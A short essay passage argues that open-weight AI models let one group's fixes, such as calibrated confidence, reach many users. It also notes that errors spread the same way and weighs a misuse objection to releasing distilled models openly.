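Open weights also let one group's correction help many others. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. If one of these developers trains a model to state its confidence accurately, it can publish the improved weights for everyone to use.

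Errors spread in the same way, and nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The owner of a proprietary chatbot can fix a fault for all its users at once, but a factory may keep running an old open-weight model for years. This could become common in China, where, according to AsiaOne, the government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Most of these users won't have the time or skills to test a model themselves.

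Anthropic raises a different objection, that releasing distilled models openly would spread dangerous capabilities beyond any government's control. That concern is about misuse, and even a perfectly honest model could be misused. For honesty alone, open weights seem to be an advantage if builders disclose the teacher and release the earlier version, and someone runs the tests.
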